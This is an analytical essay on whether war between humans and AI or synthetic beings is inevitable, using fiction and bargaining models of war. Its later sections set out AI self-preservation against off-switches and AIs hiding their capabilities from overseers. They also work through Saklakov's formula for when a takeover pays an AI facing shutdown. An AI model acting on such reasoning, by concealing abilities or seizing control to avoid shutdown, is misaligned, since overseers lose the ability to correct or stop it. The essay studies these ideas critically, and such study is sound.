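# Whether war between humans and synthetic beings is inevitable, and how groups retaliate when each is judged by its conduct

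## The claim that humans and synthetic beings must fight

Synthetic beings, or synthetics, are artificial agents that have their own goals and can act together. Many writers have claimed that humans and synthetics would inevitably go to war. The claim appears in an 1863 newspaper letter, a century of plays, films and video games, and the warnings of at least one AI researcher. More recently, a philosopher has examined a weaker version of the claim with the tools political scientists use to explain wars between states.

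The claim mixes a prediction about whether the two groups would fight with a moral question about whether either may treat the other by the standards the other has applied. Suppose that people destroy any machine they suspect of being dangerous, without waiting for it to do harm. If machines later suspect people of being dangerous, may they follow the same rule? Answering one question does not settle the other. A war could be certain and still be wrong on both sides, and a group could have the right to retaliate but never do so because it would lose more than it gained.

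### Butler, the robot revolts and Mass Effect

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the novelist Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants. He argued that people were doing the work of natural selection by keeping the useful machines and giving each generation more power to regulate itself. He thought it was "simply a question of time" before machines became supreme.

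Butler did not expect the machines to attack, though. He thought people would live under them roughly as horses and dogs live under people, and live well, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He saw the interests of the two as inseparable, at least until machines could reproduce without help. Yet the letter ends by urging humans to wage "war to the death" against every machine before it is too late. Much of this is satire (Butler also remarks that meat-eating has made farm animals happier). Still, two of the letter's ideas recur in the serious literature, a peace that rests on mutual need and an attack by the side that expects to lose ground.

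Writers soon added the revolt that Butler had left out. In *The Wreck of the World*, an 1889 novel, sentient machines rise against humanity. The best-known early example is Capek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in which robot labourers revolt against their human masters. The play ends more gently than its reputation suggests. Alquist, the surviving human, threatens to dissect one of a pair of robots. When each offers to die in the other's place, he lets them go with the words "Adam—Eve".

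The bluntest version of the claim is in BioWare's Mass Effect series of video games. Late in the third game, released in 2012, the player meets the Catalyst, an ancient intelligence. According to the games site Giant Bomb, the Catalyst believes that synthetic beings will always rebel against their organic creators, so it sends a fleet of machines through the galaxy at regular intervals to wipe out the advanced civilisations before a synthetic uprising can destroy all organic life. Its reasoning depends on the word "always", because if even one pair of creators and creations could live together, the Catalyst would be killing some civilisations unnecessarily.

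The same game contains such a pair, or something close to it. The quarians built the geth, a race of networked machines, and came to fear them as they became more intelligent. According to a blog post on Giant Bomb, the quarians attacked first and lost. Three centuries later the two can make peace, and an opinion piece on the trade site Game Developer contrasts this with the ending's premise that organic and synthetic life cannot coexist unless something magically unites them.

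Javik, another character in the game, argues instead that organics and synthetics are incompatible. He says that machines are immortal and know what they were made for, that humans and other organics are mortal and don't know their purpose, and that the galaxy has room for only one kind of mind. He wants to exterminate the synthetics first. In *No fate but what we make*, an essay on films about such wars, Swehla finds this belief at the heart of many of them, but also notices that humans often make the opening move and the machine defends itself. In the Terminator films, the defence system Skynet launches its nuclear attack when people try to shut it down. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew after lip-reading a conversation about disconnecting it. Such stories raise the question of who is in the right before anyone has settled whether war is inevitable.

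All this is good evidence of what people have claimed and feared, but not that the claim is true. An author chooses how a story ends, and peaceful coexistence is hard to make into an exciting film, so a count of robot revolts in fiction measures what audiences will pay to see. The same caution applies to stories that end well. The peace between the quarians and the geth contradicts the Catalyst's claim within the story, but it proves nothing about real machines.

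### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis, who ran research groups that tried to build artificial brains, expected this century's technology to produce "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) called a major war over them "almost certain" in the second half of the century, with deaths in the billions.

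The war de Garis forecasts is between two groups of humans, and people who cite it as a prediction of war between humans and machines have misread it. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and regard doing so as something like a religious duty. "Terrans" want to stop them, because nobody could be sure that an artilect would not come to see humans as pests, and the only way to keep that risk at zero is never to build one. The Terrans reason that killing some millions of Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people, and that they must strike first because it will be too late to fight artilects once they exist. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves, so the war may start before any artilect exists. De Garis leaves open what artilects would do if people built them. They might exterminate humanity, or they might leave the planet and ignore it.

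His support for the forecast is weak. He asked audiences at his talks to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, expected about one in ten to say yes, and got splits near fifty-fifty. A vote at a lecture is poor evidence that people would kill over the question. He got the figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars through 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. At most, this estimates how bad a major war would be if one happened, and it has no bearing on whether one will. He also argues that commercial and military rivalry will make the research nearly impossible to stop. This is plausible, and it gives the two camps something to quarrel about, but it doesn't show that they would settle the quarrel by force. He compares their dispute to the one over who should own capital,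 which produced the Cold War. The two leading powers in that conflict never fought each other directly, although their proxies did, with terrible loss of life.

De Garis is inconsistent about how sure he is that war will come. In the 2001 text he calls the conflict "inevitable" and says he has lain awake without finding a way out, yet he also says he is writing so that humanity can choose whether to stop the Cosmists. Seven years later, in a conference paper also titled *The Artilect War*, de Garis wrote at different points that the war will kill billions, that it is likely, and that the dispute may lead to it. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an earlier magazine interview in which de Garis did picture a way out, with the Cosmists escaping from an Earth that the Terrans dominate. Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, took the familiar phrase "almost inevitable",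 which is not de Garis's own, from an encyclopedia's summary before arguing that no such war need happen. Notaro's reply is mostly an appeal to people to communicate and cooperate, and it does not explain what would stop the Terrans from striking.

Butler and de Garis both touch on the moral question when they discuss animals. Butler says that people treat their livestock kindly, so machines will probably treat people kindly. De Garis points out that nobody thinks twice before swatting a mosquito, and asks why an artilect should think twice about killing a human. They reach opposite conclusions, but both predict how stronger creatures would treat humans from how humans treat weaker ones. Neither argues that an artilect would be entitled to treat people as people treat mosquitoes.

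### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The changes in de Garis's wording matter because "inevitable" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would count against each.

- **War under all conditions.** Whatever anyone does, and however the two groups come to be placed, they fight. This is the Catalyst's view.
- **War unless something is done.** Left alone, events run towards war, but people or synthetics could change the course. De Garis must hold something like this when he asks humanity to choose in time.
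- **War merely likely.** The chance is high enough to worry about, and nobody claims certainty.

The claim that humans and synthetic beings must fight under all conditions is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. No historical case could exist yet, but a model is enough if it has a peaceful equilibrium under plausible conditions. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. If each side would be worse off attacking while the other stays peaceful, peace can hold without trust or affection. The conditions must be plausible because an implausible model, such as one in which synthetics want nothing that humans want, would refute only the claim that war is logically necessary, which probably nobody believes.

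Proving that a peaceful equilibrium can exist does not rule out the other two readings. War may still come unless someone acts to prevent it, because the two sides may never reach that equilibrium, or may need treaties and inspectors to stay in it. The proof also doesn't show how likely war is. Estimating that requires knowing how often the conditions for peace would hold in practice, which takes evidence about people and machines as well as mathematics.

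### What counts as a war, and who would fight it

The most careful treatment of the claim, the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues only that there is a significant chance of war. Goldstein defines war broadly as any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". This definition excludes a factory robot crushing a worker, even a very serious crime by a single AI, and a bitter dispute over resources that has not turned violent.

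Goldstein considers a war between humanity, in practice mostly its states, and a set of AIs with three features: they are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with human goals; they can anticipate what others will do and plan around it; and their power is roughly on a human scale. He leaves out very unequal contests, which he compares to people stepping on ant-hills. He gives several reasons to expect misalignment. Modern AI systems acquire goals through training; developers do not write them in directly. The reward used in training may not match what the developers meant, or a goal that looked right in training may turn out wrong in new surroundings. AIs may also compete with humans for power and resources, which make almost any goal easier to pursue.

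Misalignment alone is not enough to cause a war. Goldstein stresses that most conflicts never become wars. He builds on the bargaining model, in which fighting destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off.

Goldstein thinks synthetic beings could fight humans even without a government of their own. He also sketches how they might form one, starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then moving to pooled funds and mutual protection, and finally to taxes backed by force. Most wars today are civil wars, and they cause most war deaths. Synthetics inside existing states could fight a civil war, and he suggests that they would have a powerful motive if people kept them as slaves. They could also fight as guerrillas, with only loose coordination. The synthetic side could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies,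 or a corporation of different AIs.

This answers the sceptic, but it makes the limits of the definition less clear. A thousand machines that each break the law for their own reasons are committing separate crimes rather than waging war. They become a party to a war when their violence is sustained and serves a goal they share. The human party is also hard to define. De Garis's scenario has humans on both sides, and a war between two states with loyal synthetics in both armies would not count as a war between humans and synthetics.

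### Expected value and the prisoner's dilemma

War and peace can be compared by their expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. In one of Goldstein's examples, a side has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole prize, and the fighting destroys 20% of it. The expected value of war is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original prize, so a side that already holds more than 0.4 does better by leaving things as they are.

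That calculation takes the other side's behaviour as given. When each side's best choice depends on what the other does, the problem becomes a game. The game people most often use to explain needless conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the peace or attack. The table gives the payoffs, with the humans' number first.

| | Synthetics keep the peace | Synthetics attack |
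|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking is better for the humans whatever the synthetics do. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the synthetics keep the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if they attack. The same holds for the synthetics, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Each side then gets 1, when both could have had 3 by keeping the peace. Even if the humans are 90% sure that the synthetics will keep the peace, attacking has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, compared with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for keeping the peace.

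In a single round, any payoffs ranked in the same order give the same result. If humans and synthetics faced this game once, with nothing outside it to restrain them, two rational sides would fight. The weak point is the premise that they face this game. The 5 in the table is based on the assumption that a surprise attack on a peaceful neighbour leaves the attacker better off than peace would, which is an empirical claim that needs to be defended.

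Goldstein himself uses a different game to model whether a war that has begun stays limited or becomes total. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4. If both go all out, each gets 0.1. If only one goes all out, it gets 0.3 and its opponent gets 0. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a side that broke it would drop from 0.4 to 0.3. Mutual total war is also an equilibrium, since a side that held back alone would drop from 0.1 to 0. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected value only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. If both sides expect total war, each therefore has reason to go all out, and total war results.

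## Why two sides that both lose by fighting may still fight

The limited-war game shows how a war can get out of hand once it has begun, but it doesn't explain why two rational sides would begin one. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, stated this problem in a form that later work has kept. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy lives and property. Whatever settlement they end up with, they could have agreed on it at the start and avoided those losses. Fearon thought that most of the usual explanations missed this. For example, the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other makes war possible, but it doesn't explain why they would fight when they could settle the dispute with less destruction.

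To explain a war between humans and synthetics, one therefore has to say what would prevent them from settling.

### The deals that beat war

The bargaining model treats war as a lottery. Two sides, A and B, contest a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. In the earlier example, the odds are even and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, so war is worth 0.4 to each side.

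A will refuse any share below 0.4. B will refuse any split that leaves B with less than 0.4, which means any split that gives A more than 0.6. Every division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting. In general the range runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), and its width is d, exactly the amount that a war would destroy. (Goldstein words the upper end loosely, as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the least B will accept and not the most A can get.)

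Unequal odds shift the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but they don't eliminate it. If A would win nine times in ten, the range is 0.72 to 0.92. B gets little from such a deal, but still more than it could expect from fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) points out that when both sides know the odds and can rely on the deal, a side under threat always prefers to concede enough to avoid war, however much that is. If B gives A exactly what A could expect from war, B keeps everything else, including the part that the war would have destroyed. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), add that even a side certain to lose may keep something, because it can still inflict losses on the winner.

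This refutes the claim that humans and synthetics must fight in all circumstances. Even with opposed goals and no affection for each other, they would have some way to divide what they both want so that neither gains by attacking, provided that they agree on the odds of winning and those odds don't change. In an article published online by the journal *AI & Society* in July 2025, Goldstein argues that these conditions are unusually likely to fail between humans and AIs. He gives three causes of war: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

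Some prizes may be impossible to divide. Javik makes this kind of claim in Mass Effect when he argues that the galaxy has room for only one kind of mind. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could make war rational but doubts that many exist, since the sides can usually add payments, link one issue to another or take turns. Powell thinks that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. Two evenly matched sides could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.4 from war. But the loser may fight anyway, and surely will if the prize is survival, so the obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to honour the result.

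### Disagreement about who would win

The range exists only if the two sides roughly agree on the odds. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 70%, while synthetics put it at 40%. Humans will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Synthetics expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, so they will leave humans at most 0.52, and no split will satisfy both.

Suppose the humans put their own chance of winning at h, and the synthetics put the humans' chance at s. If war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), a deal requires that 0.8h be no more than 1 − 0.8(1 − s), or h − s ≤ 0.25. No deal exists if the two sides are so optimistic about their own chances that h exceeds s by more than 25 percentage points. For other values of d, the threshold is d/(1 − d). If war destroys only 5% of the prize, a gap of just over 5 points is enough to rule out a deal. If it destroys half, no gap is large enough. If each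 side thinks the other is stronger, the range of possible deals widens because both will settle for less.

Goldstein gives many reasons why humans and AIs might struggle to predict how a war between them would go. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The fighting might be mostly digital, which has little precedent, and biological weapons might not affect machines. There has been no earlier war between humans and AIs for either side to learn from. Engineers have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems can behave unexpectedly outside the settings in which people tested them. They may also make decisions faster than people can follow.

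Most of this shows that the odds would be hard to estimate, not that the two sides' estimates would diverge. Goldstein recognises this and adds three reasons why they might. AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. Humans may be overconfident, because people who can only see AI as a docile tool will put their own chance of victory at 1. Each side also has reason to bluff, which works better when nobody knows the truth. The overconfidence argument seems the best, since overconfidence pushes the estimates apart in a predictable direction, whereas a different method of analysis could just as easily make one side too pessimistic. Humans who were certain of winning would demand 0.8 of the prize, which synthetics would concede only if they put the humans' chance at 75% or more.

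In Slantchev's version of the model, the danger of war depends on how much the sides disagree about some fact, multiplied by how much that fact would change the odds of winning. Suppose synthetics have an untried cyberweapon that would raise their chance of winning from 30% to 90% if it worked, and that the two sides' combined losses from war would equal 20% of what is at stake. No deal is acceptable to both sides if the synthetics' estimate of the chance that the weapon works is more than a third (about 33 percentage points) higher than the humans' estimate, because 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. This makes untested technology dangerous, and much of the technology in a first war between humans and AIs would be untested.

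Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak side wants to look strong to get a better deal, and a strong side may pretend to be weak, as Slantchev shows with the Korean War. In 1950 the United States was trying to find out whether China would intervene. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them at night to avoid American planes. Revealing them might have deterred the Americans from advancing, but it might also have exposed the soldiers to bombing. The Americans saw no preparations, took this as a sign of weakness, and advanced north into the Chinese force.

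In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove that better diplomacy cannot always prevent war when neither side can verify the other's strength. Suppose that the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal 20% of the prize's value, and that each side's hidden strength can change the chance of winning by up to 40 percentage points. War must then break out at least a quarter of the time, whatever procedure the negotiators follow. A strong side has to get more than a weak one, and only a risk of war deters a weak side from claiming to be strong. But if both sides know the balance of power, and the only secret is how much each minds fighting, dividing the prize in proportion to strength can keep the peace every time. So for preventing this kind of war, knowing what an AI can do matters more than knowing exactly what it wants.

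Greater intelligence may not help much either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes such bargaining failures to the parties' strategic incentives, which general advances in AI would not remove by default.

A war caused by mutual optimism tends to correct that optimism. As Slantchev explains, battles reveal who is stronger, so the two sides' estimates converge and a deal becomes possible again. Disagreement about the odds is therefore a poor explanation for a long war. After a few years, as Powell notes, the two sides usually know each other's strength fairly well, but some keep fighting.

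### Power that shifts before the next bargain

Suppose both sides know the odds exactly, but the odds are about to change. Humans and synthetics bargain twice, each time over a prize worth 1. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 in round one, but only 0.2 in round two. A war in round one settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of each prize. In round two, the synthetics make an offer, and humans can accept it or fight.

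In round two, war is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to humans, so the synthetics offer 0.16 and humans accept. In round one, the synthetics can offer at most the whole prize, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 to humans. War in round one is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, so humans attack whatever the synthetics offer.

| | Humans | Synthetics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in round one | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
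| Best peace that humans can count on | 1.16 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| A deal both prefer to war (humans get 1, then 0.4) | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

The deal in the bottom row would suit both sides. But in round two, humans can no longer enforce it, and the synthetics gain by cutting the human share from 0.4 to 0.16. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. The result is a preventive war, in which the declining side strikes before its rival grows stronger. Goldstein adds that the rising side may anticipate this and strike first.

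The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the humans' chance fell only to 0.35, peace could match war's 1.28. If humans made the offer in round two, they could hold out for 0.36, and peace would be worth 1.36, compared with 1.28 for war. If war destroyed more than about 29% of the prizes, attacking would bring no gain.

Patience makes peace harder to keep, at least when war causes only a one-time loss. Baliga and Sjöström prove this for a version of the model with no final round. Suppose each year counts for 95% of the year before, and a rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 20% to 30%. No peace can last if the two sides' combined loss from war would be less than about 1.7 times one year's prize, because the winner's gains go on for ever while the loss happens only once. Peace is easier to keep if war would do damage that the winner could not repair. If war destroyed a fifth of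 the prize for good, and the sides valued the future almost as much as the present, one fixed split could satisfy both of them before and after any shift of up to 25 percentage points in their chances of winning.

Preventive attacks do happen. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from overtaking it. Butler's call to destroy the machines before it was too late has the same logic, as does the Terrans' plan to strike before anyone builds an artilect.

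Goldstein expects AIs to grow more powerful for three reasons. Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs, so that each gain speeds up the next. The sudden gains worry him most, because a fast shift leaves the declining side little time to find allies or reach a settlement. But this argument is in tension with his point about information failures. If nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, then nobody can tell from rising scores how fast that chance is rising. A general increase in AI power still seems likely, but its size and speed, which determine whether a preventive war is worth fighting, are much less certain.

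Synthetics could try to reassure people by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about promises by a state that holds powerful AI, in particular the United States, but the obstacles it describes also apply to synthetics. A commitment that looks substantial today may be trivial compared with what the side making it could later gain from an overwhelming advantage. Others may also doubt that this side's benign preferences will last once such power is within reach. They might doubt synthetics even more, since further training can change what an AI wants.

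### Off-switches and self-improvement

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Goldstein gives two examples involving AIs. Humans may want an off-switch, but an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. AIs may want the right to improve themselves, but humans become weaker if they grant it. Israel and its neighbours had a similar problem in 1967 over the Golan Heights, since whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

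An example from Baliga and Sjöström shows how this can block a deal. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the prize, so a larger share makes B stronger. B starts with a share of 0.1 and would rather fight than keep it, since war is worth 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44 to B. A expects 0.36 from war, so A will let B have as much as 0.64 to avoid it. But with 0.64, B's chance of winning rises to about 0.76, and war is now worth about 0.66 to B. B would take the concession and attack anyway. Only a share of at least two-thirds would satisfy B, and A would rather fight than give that much. The survey calls this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders who then came back for more.

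Goldstein concludes that no obvious compromise is possible over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift some power. This looks too strong, since a small shift in power doesn't rule out a deal. Baliga and Sjöström describe a way to avoid fighting when power rises smoothly with what a side holds and each side can make short-term promises. A hands over one small slice at a time, and each slice secures another period of peace. Humans and AIs might do the same with self-improvement by allowing a small increase in computing power, checking the result and then allowing another. The method fails if some slice brings a sudden jump in power. The case against compromise therefore depends on the risk that an AI that designs better versions of itself might produce such a jump.

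An off-switch is harder to divide, because one that works only a little barely serves its purpose. The two sides might start with a switch that covers only some machines, or one that several people must agree to use. An AI would lose less by accepting either, but humans would also gain less safety.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause is about how bad a war becomes. In his limited-war game, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If q is the probability that it does, holding back is worth 0.4q and going all out is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.5.

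Goldstein chose these payoffs as an illustration, and the threshold depends on them. If escalating alone brought 0.2 instead of 0.3, a one-in-three chance that the other side would show restraint would be enough to justify restraint. If it brought 0.38, each side would need to be about 83% sure that the other would show restraint. Restraint is therefore fragile when a surprise attack gains almost as much as mutual restraint.

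Enemies who can't talk need another way to predict each other. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought they rely on focal points, which are obvious choices that two sides can settle on without talking. For instance, if two people win a prize for secretly naming the same positive number, they tend to pick 1. Focal points in war include rivers, coastlines, borders, and the line between nuclear weapons and all others. In Korea, for example, China and the United States fought each other without attacking each other's territory.

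Many of these lines exist because both sides have things that fall on each side of them, such as soldiers and civilians. An army that spares enemy cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein fears that AIs would have no cities or farmland, and no civilians, since a general-purpose system could join the fighting at any time. Their data centres might stand inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing the humans who live nearby. Retaliating in kind might also be hard when the two sides have so little in common.

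This may exaggerate the difference. Synthetics run on hardware that needs buildings, cooling and electricity. Humans need electricity too, so a rule against attacking power stations could protect both sides.

A more serious difficulty is that this third cause, the lack of focal points, weakens the other two. If both sides expect total war and each would get 0.1 from it, then war destroys four-fifths of the prize, and any split that gives humans between 0.1 and 0.9 is better for both than fighting. No disagreement about the odds could eliminate that range. The preventive attack in the two-round case would no longer be worthwhile either, since its value to humans would drop from 1.28 to 0.32. A lack of focal points would make war more destructive but, if both sides saw this in advance, less likely. The danger is that one side starts a war that it wrongly expects to stay small.

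### Would the remedies work?

Goldstein proposes better measurement of what AIs can do, especially in war, along with research into how they reason, war games that involve them, and designs that analyse evidence as humans do. In the example above, if the two sides' estimates of the odds came within 25 points of each other, their disagreement would no longer give them a reason to fight. But AIs can influence what the tests show. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers people who would halt any AI they found to be highly capable. Every highly capable AI then hides its ability, provided that such AIs are not too common and that hiding doesn't disadvantage them too much. Even an AI that shares human goals does this if it values continuing to operate, so hiding doesn't prove hostility. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt an AI should not depend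 on capability alone.

States have similar reasons to avoid inspections. A frightened neighbour may attack if an inspection shows that a country is armed, and a greedy one may attack if it shows that the country is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade, and did not reveal the truth either time. Accurate knowledge can also make war more likely. Powell notes that the more the British government learned about Hitler's aims in 1939, the surer it became that it could not satisfy him. A perfect measure of AI progress would remove disagreement about the odds, but humans would also know from it exactly when their advantage was about to disappear.

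Capping the growth of AI capabilities addresses that problem directly. The cap doesn't have to stop growth. In the two-round case, it only has to keep the humans' chance of winning at 0.35 or higher. But somebody must enforce it, and a cap is one of the bargains over self-improvement that Goldstein considers difficult. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström survey, one side can invest in a new weapon while its rival sees only unreliable signs of the work. The rival may attack on suspicion alone, and the more patient the investing side is, the more it gains by cheating, because the weapon's benefits last forever. An AI that expected to run indefinitely could be very patient. Mohseni suggests binding AIs to future terms while humans can still halt them, because terms negotiated later will reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. The timing is right, but the commitment would have to hold an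 AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing focal points by giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any fighting could centre on its border. He also revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists", which in this case might match each human city to a cluster of computers. A border would make restraint easier to recognise. But the territory would also give AIs resources that they could turn into power, as in Ethelred's trap, and making war less destructive would narrow the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Partition also has a mixed record among humans. The research that Baliga and Sjöström cite finds conflict most common where ethnic groups are partly separated and the boundaries between them are unclear. An AI state in Antarctica would closely resemble this situation, because most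 AIs would still run in data centres in human countries.

Political inclusion could mean making AIs citizens of existing democracies or helping them found a democratic state of their own. Goldstein also favours contract and property rights, which would increase the gains from peace. His evidence for political inclusion is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. But some explanations for peace between human democracies may not extend to AIs. One is that ordinary citizens suffer the harms of war and can punish leaders who lose one. It isn't clear that an AI with backup copies would suffer those harms. Partial inclusion could also backfire. In a model by Baliga, Sjöström and a colleague, the most dangerous leaders are those who answer to a small hawkish group, because they fear losing office if they look weak. An AI government that answered to a few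 powerful systems might behave like those leaders.

Inclusion also brings back the commitment problem. A minority that joins a state usually has to give up its own armed forces, and a later majority can overturn the laws that protect it. Synthetics would have reason to worry about this, and so would humans if a synthetic citizen could make a million copies of itself before an election.

Goldstein also suggests building AIs on very different designs, so that they would struggle to act together. But AIs that can't organise a war may not be able to keep an agreement either, because they would have no leader who could negotiate with humans and commit the rest to the terms.

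### What the model leaves out

The model has two rational parties, each with one set of goals. Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while others suffer the harm, although he thought the second kind very important in practice. Goldstein calls his analysis a worst case, since war can occur even when both sides play their best strategies. Adding human weaknesses could make the outlook worse. As he notes, a government might blame AIs for unemployment and start a war on them as a distraction. No deal with the AIs would then help, because the government would want the war itself.

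In the model, peace also uses up no resources, whereas in practice guarding against a rival uses them up year after year. Powell shows that this burden can cause a war without any disagreement or shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the prize once, and armed peace uses up more than a fifth in every round, both sides may prefer to fight once so that they can stop arming. Permanent monitoring of synthetics would be part of this burden, as would whatever resources synthetics used to protect themselves.

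Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, which he regards as a wide middle range. But if AI abilities can leap in the way he fears, AIs might cross that range quickly, leaving little time for the bargains and institutions he recommends.

Nobody has data on a war between humans and AIs, so estimates of how often these failures would occur have to rely on analogy with states. Even for states, it is hard to predict particular wars with the model. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ends in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Goldstein gives good reasons to think the conditions would be present more often between humans and AIs than between two human states, but he doesn't quantify his "significant chance"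 of war, and the model can't be used to calculate it.

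## Models in which fighting is the only stable outcome, and what would change them

The bargaining model assumes that some deal would suit both sides and is used to explain what stops them from making it. In two recent models, however, humans and a misaligned AI have no stable peace under the conditions they describe, and each side does best by striking. The mathematics proves that sides with certain payoffs will fight, but it can't show that humans and synthetics would have those payoffs, so it matters how easily the result changes when the assumptions do.

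### What an AI gains by removing its off-switch

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward r for each time step it keeps running. While it submits to people, they shut it down permanently with probability p at each step. It can instead seize control for a one-time penalty C, after which nobody can shut it down. The AI discounts the future, so each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

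Submission is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because the AI's chance of still running falls a little at every step. Seizing control is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C, because the AI gives up one step's reward during the takeover and then collects r for ever. The gain from confrontation is the difference between the two:

Δ = γr/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, a secure future is worth 99 and submission 50.25, so the AI gains from a takeover if it means giving up less than about 48.75 steps of reward. This AI would give up nearly half the value of a secure future to remove a 1% risk per step. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, would give up no more than about 3.7 steps. With γ = 0.5, it would not take over even if it had to give up nothing and faced a 50% risk of shutdown per step.

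Saklakov's formula also covers lower shutdown risks, though he doesn't work out these cases himself. If the risk is 0.1% per step instead of 1%, submission is worth about 91, and the most that a patient AI (γ = 0.99) would give up for a takeover drops from 48.75 steps to 8. At a risk below about 0.01%, submission is better even if the AI gives up nothing beyond the one step that a takeover uses.

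He also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, and failure means losing everything, then an attempt that uses no resources is worth 99 multiplied by its chance of success. For the attempt to be better than submission, that chance has to be above about 0.51 if the shutdown risk is 1%, and above about 0.92 if the risk is 0.1%. He assumes, too, that the AI earns as much without people as with them. If losing its human partners cut its reward in half, even a takeover that was certain to succeed and used no resources would be worth only 49.5, slightly less than submission.

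The length of a step matters too. If a step is a day, a 1% risk means the AI has about a 97% chance of being switched off within a year. That could be realistic for a commercial product that its maker will soon replace, but not for a system that people plan to run for decades.

Saklakov also argues more broadly, from a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that for almost any goal an AI might have, its best plan will eventually be to take over. His own formula contradicts this, since it gives several cases in which submission is better. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and seizing control is the only sure way to do that in his model because he gives the AI no alternatives, such as bargaining or making itself too useful to switch off.

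### When people expect the AI to strike

So far the humans have been a fixed risk in the background. Saklakov then lets them choose. They can trust the AI or pre-empt it by shutting it down, while the AI can cooperate or fight. His main theorem is that no stable peace exists once Δ is zero or more. An AI that gains by fighting would betray people who trusted it, and people who foresee this shut it down first. The AI foresees that in turn and has no reason to hold back. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. (At exactly zero, peace would still be an equilibrium in the usual sense, since the AI gains nothing by switching. Saklakov needs the extra assumption that an indifferent AI can't be relied on.)

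His definition of conflict includes the case in which people switch off the machine before it does anything. That may be a loss for both sides, but it isn't a war. The theorem leads to large-scale, sustained violence only if we also assume that the AI can resist long enough for a prolonged fight, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier assumption that it wins at once.

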